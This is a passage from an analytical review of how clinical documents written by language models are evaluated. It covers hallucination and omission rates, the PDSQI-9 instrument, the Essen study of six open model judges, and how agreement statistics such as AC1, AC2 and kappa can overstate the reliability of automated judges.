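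High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly every statement is supported. With the negative verdicts merged, VeriFact's best result on machine-written sentences was 92.8% raw agreement and an AC1 of 0.92. By the AC1 formula, for the two figures to be that close, about 95% of the verdicts must have been "supported" (92% to 98%, allowing for rounding). A program that called every sentence supported would never catch an error, but it would agree with the clinicians about as often as VeriFact did.

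The clinicians' labels are least reliable for unsupported statements, which matter most. Where at least one of the three clinicians chose "not supported", pairs agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. This is partly arithmetic, because only one of the three pairs agrees when the clinicians split two to one. But the figure would be much higher if all three had often chosen "not supported" together. Based on the preprint's counts, they did so for only about one in fifteen of these statements. This makes it hard to measure an automated judge's accuracy on unsupported statements.

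*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) tested a different checker on statements from the same dataset, about 8% of which were "not supported". Only 29% of the checker's confident flags were correct, and they caught 18% of the unsupported statements. Out of 1,000 statements, it would flag about 50, 14 of them correctly, and miss 66 of the 80 unsupported ones, yet it would still classify about 90% of the statements correctly. VeriFact may well do better, but we can't tell from a figure like 93.2%.

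### Labelling every sentence by hand

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check generated notes for both hallucinations and omissions. The researchers tested 18 versions of a note-writing system on 25 simulated primary care consultations, producing 450 notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 reviewed each note. A hallucination was a sentence in the note without evidence in the transcript, and an omission was a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

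The last two columns below come from dividing the counts by 450.

| | Share of sentences | Per note | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) | 3.8 | 0.64 |

Omissions are a little over twice as common as hallucinations by percentage but nine times as common by count per note, because the percentages have different denominators and a transcript contains a lot of greetings and small talk that nobody would put in a note. The last column is the most useful for someone who signs the notes. It shows about one major hallucination in every five notes and two major omissions in every three. The omission counts may be somewhat high, since a fact that took the patient three sentences to explain could be counted three times.

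The rates also combine results from good and bad versions of the system. Between two versions with different prompts, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 over the 25 consultations, and major hallucinations fell from four to one. Another version, which listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Listing facts first made these notes worse, although it helped model judges find omissions in finished notes.

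### PDSQI-9 and the case for model judges

Marking every sentence is too slow for routine use. The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, or PDSQI-9, rates a whole summary of a patient's record on nine criteria: whether it is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible and succinct, and whether it cites its sources, synthesises the information and avoids stigmatising language. Clinicians at University Hospital Essen, in Germany, used adapted versions with mostly five-point scales. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.96 on summaries of medical reports and 0.80 on summaries of nursing records.

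PDSQI-9 scores truth-related and stylistic qualities separately, so an evaluator can see whether a summary is well organised but inaccurate. However, the rater must know the record well enough to notice omissions.

Language models have done well as judges using PDSQI-9. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which OpenAI's o3-mini used it to score English summaries. The intraclass correlation between the model's scores and clinicians' was 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854), where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the median difference was zero. The model took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes.

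MedHELM, a large set of medical benchmarks, grades answers with a jury of several models. Pakull and colleagues give the jury's agreement with clinicians as 0.47, which is only moderate but higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other. The jury is therefore a reasonable stand-in for one more clinician on those tasks, but the clinicians' disagreement also means that the tasks leave a lot of room for opinion.

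The results are less consistently favourable for completeness. In another study that Genovese and colleagues review, five open models graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions. Their average accuracy was 0.976 in judging whether an answer matched the scientific consensus, but 0.682 in judging whether content was missing. One model's accuracy on the second question was 0.13.

### Six judges at a German hospital

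In November 2026, Pakull and colleagues published the most detailed test so far of automated judges of clinical documents. They asked what would change if a hospital replaced its expert panel with a language model. All the texts came from routine care at Essen, and clinicians had already graded them for other studies.

| Texts | Experts' task | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Score seven qualities | 105 summaries |
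| Summaries of nursing records | Score ten qualities | 97 summaries |
| Discharge summaries, one by a clinician and one by a model | Choose the better of the two on five questions | 35 pairs |
| Letters explaining cancer treatment advice to patients | Flag errors | 710 sections |

The six judges were open models with 24 to 235 billion parameters, because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. Pakull and colleagues tried each with a plain prompt, with the detailed rules used to train the human raters, and with example judgements. They also combined three of the judges into a jury. For the comparison with the experts, they then picked one of the best-aligned judges for each task. These are the results:

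| Task | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 57.2% of scores changed category | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Comparing | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Flagging errors | 10.2% of major or critical errors missed | 5% to 18% |

### Scores that are too generous

The 57.2% sounds worse than it is, because a change from 4 to 5 counts as much as a change from 1 to 5. It should also be compared with how often a single clinician matches the panel. The audit's human benchmark for average error was 0.53 points on the report summaries and 0.82 on the nursing summaries, so individual clinicians must also have differed from their colleagues quite often.

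The direction of the errors is more worrying. The judge for this task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with example judgements, scored the report summaries on average 1.31 points too high for succinctness and 0.66 points too high for accuracy, so a hospital that relied on it would think those summaries more accurate than its own clinicians did. It scored nursing summaries about a point too low for thoroughness.

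The same judge overrated the usefulness of the report summaries by 0.54 points and underrated that of the nursing summaries by 0.21, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct its scores.

Pakull and colleagues also report that judges differed most from the experts where the experts were unanimous, but this result depends on the measure. They compared the spread of the judge's scores with the spread of the experts' scores, so when all the experts give a 4, any other score counts as a large departure. The judges' average error in points was slightly lower on the unanimous items.

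### Comparing two discharge summaries

The judges did worst when comparing two summaries. Over all five questions, their AC1 with the experts was between 0.20 and 0.50. On the question of which summary was more complete, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, so some judges did no better than chance. The experts' agreement with each other on that question was only 0.51, which limits what any judge could achieve, but the best judge was still well below that. A judge that compares two summaries has to notice what each leaves out, and model judges also did worst on omissions in consultation notes.

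Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Between 17% and 34% of verdicts changed. MedGemma, Google's medical model, was the least stable. It matched the experts 54% of the time when the clinician's summary came first and 30% when it came second. For gpt-oss-120b the figures were 50% and 48%.

Pakull and colleagues conclude that all the judges were biased towards model-written text. Their main evidence is that when the summaries swapped order, verdicts moved towards the model's summary far more often than towards the clinician's. For MedGemma, 32% of verdicts moved towards the model's summary and 2% towards the clinician's. But a judge with a steady preference for model-written text would choose it in both orders, so its verdict wouldn't change. The accuracy figures suggest that the changes were measured from the order with the clinician's summary first to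 the reverse order. If so, a judge that favours whichever summary comes first would produce the same pattern.

Experts preferred the clinician's summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, chose the clinician's summary in 66.3% and the model's in 33.7%. Its more frequent choice of the model's text may reflect bias, but an unbiased judge that got 29% of the comparisons wrong at random would also choose the model's text about a third of the time.

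Genovese and colleagues describe better evidence of the bias from G-Eval, an earlier method in which GPT-4 scored summaries one at a time, so order could not affect the scores. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher scores than human-written ones even where human annotators preferred the human-written ones. Self-recognition doesn't seem to explain the Essen results, since the model that wrote the summaries was also one of the judges, and other judges moved towards its text more often than it did.

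Either bias would distort a benchmark that compares machine-written text with clinicians' text. Order bias is easier to deal with, because the tester can run every pair in both orders and treat a reversed verdict as a tie.

### Finding errors in letters to patients

As a judge, Qwen3-235B with the detailed rules missed 10.2% of the serious errors, while MedGemma with the same kind of prompt missed 87%. Qwen's reasoning version, which works through a problem before answering, raised fewer false alarms than the non-reasoning one but missed 38% of the serious errors.

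The Qwen judge that caught the most errors also had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts, with an AC1 of 0.517 compared with a median of about 0.84. Errors were rare, occurring in roughly 90 of the 710 sections, judging from the confidence interval. A program that automatically passed every section would get an AC1 of about 0.85 and miss every error. A hospital that chose its judge by AC1 could therefore choose one that was nearly useless for safety.

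The Qwen judge caught 90% of the errors, but its agreement was low (an AC1 of 0.517), so it must have flagged about 280 sections, about 200 of them wrongly. It could still be useful as a first filter, because clinicians would find 90% of the serious errors by reading 40% of the sections. If it were the only check, about nine flawed sections would reach cancer patients.

Prompts that helped on one task often hurt on another. Prompts with detailed rules increased every model's scoring errors but helped four of the six models catch more mistakes in letters. Prompts with examples improved all six models on comparisons but reduced the share of mistakes Qwen3-235B caught by about 15 points. No prompt improved any model on all three tasks, so a good result for scoring doesn't show that the same judge can be trusted to flag errors.

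### How both sets of results can hold

By the customary labels, the Essen judges' overall agreement with the experts' scores was also "substantial" to "almost perfect". Measured with AC2, a version of Gwet's coefficient, it was 0.62 to 0.87 on the report summaries and 0.69 to 0.86 on the nursing summaries.

AC2 gives partial credit for near misses. On a five-point scale with the weights used at Essen, a score one point off gets 1 − (1/4)² = 0.94 of full credit. A judge that scored every summary exactly one point too high would never match the experts, yet would still get 94% weighted agreement before the correction for chance. This is reasonable if a one-point difference doesn't matter, but not if the hospital's pass mark falls between 3 and 4, because one point can then decide whether a summary passes.

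Pooling also hides differences between criteria. On the nursing summaries, every judge scored above 0.9 for how succinct and well organised the text was, but only 0.45 to 0.68 for accuracy. An average over all the criteria can be high because the judges are good at assessing style. The PDSQI-9 result of 0.818 and the MedHELM result of 0.47 are both pooled, so neither shows how well the judges assessed accuracy or completeness separately.

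Raw agreement is also a problem because it can exceed Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three general benchmarks, with about 541,000 judgements in all. The table shows the size of the gap.

| Benchmark | What judges decide | Average gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which of two chatbot answers people prefer | 38.6 points | 33.8 to 41.3 |
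| JudgeBench | Which of two answers is correct | 23.7 points | 8.1 to 38.5 |
| RewardBench | Which of two answers is the accepted one | 10.2 points | 5.8 to 21.3 |

Norman and colleagues' introduction gives the gap between raw agreement and kappa as 33 to 41 points, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* repeats the figure. Both omit that this range applies only to MT-Bench. Even on MT-Bench, chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511. If the two verdicts were equally common, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the gap seems to come from ties, because raw agreement left out the pairs that people had called a tie and kappa apparently included them. Chance alone more plausibly accounts for 10 to 15 points when the verdicts are balanced, and it can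 account for far more when one verdict dominates, as in discharge summaries.

The choice of expert reference can matter as much as the choice of statistic. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first standard is very lenient because the judge needs to agree with only one expert.

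Judges also differ, and a judge's rank on one task poorly predicts its rank on another. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The small model Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position 69% of the time, yet it gave almost the same verdicts every time it repeated the test, so consistency doesn't show that a judge is fair. The order of the answers had a negligible effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so the instability at Essen may be less of a problem with the strongest commercial models, which the hospital didn't test.

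Adding judges doesn't reliably correct their errors, because voting removes only the errors that judges make independently. MedHELM's jury did well, but the jury at Essen was no better than its members. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges decided whether answers showed appropriate uncertainty. All four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, and combining their verdicts did not bring them closer to the clinicians' judgements.

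Language may also explain part of the difference. The PDSQI-9 study used English summaries and a commercial model, while the Essen study used German texts and open models. Pakull and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges were less consistent outside English, but they didn't run their own judges on English texts. They also used different documents for scoring, comparing and flagging, so the poor results on comparisons could be due to the discharge summaries rather than the task. Running the six open judges on the English PDSQI-9 summaries would help separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the language, without any German patient's data having to leave the hospital.
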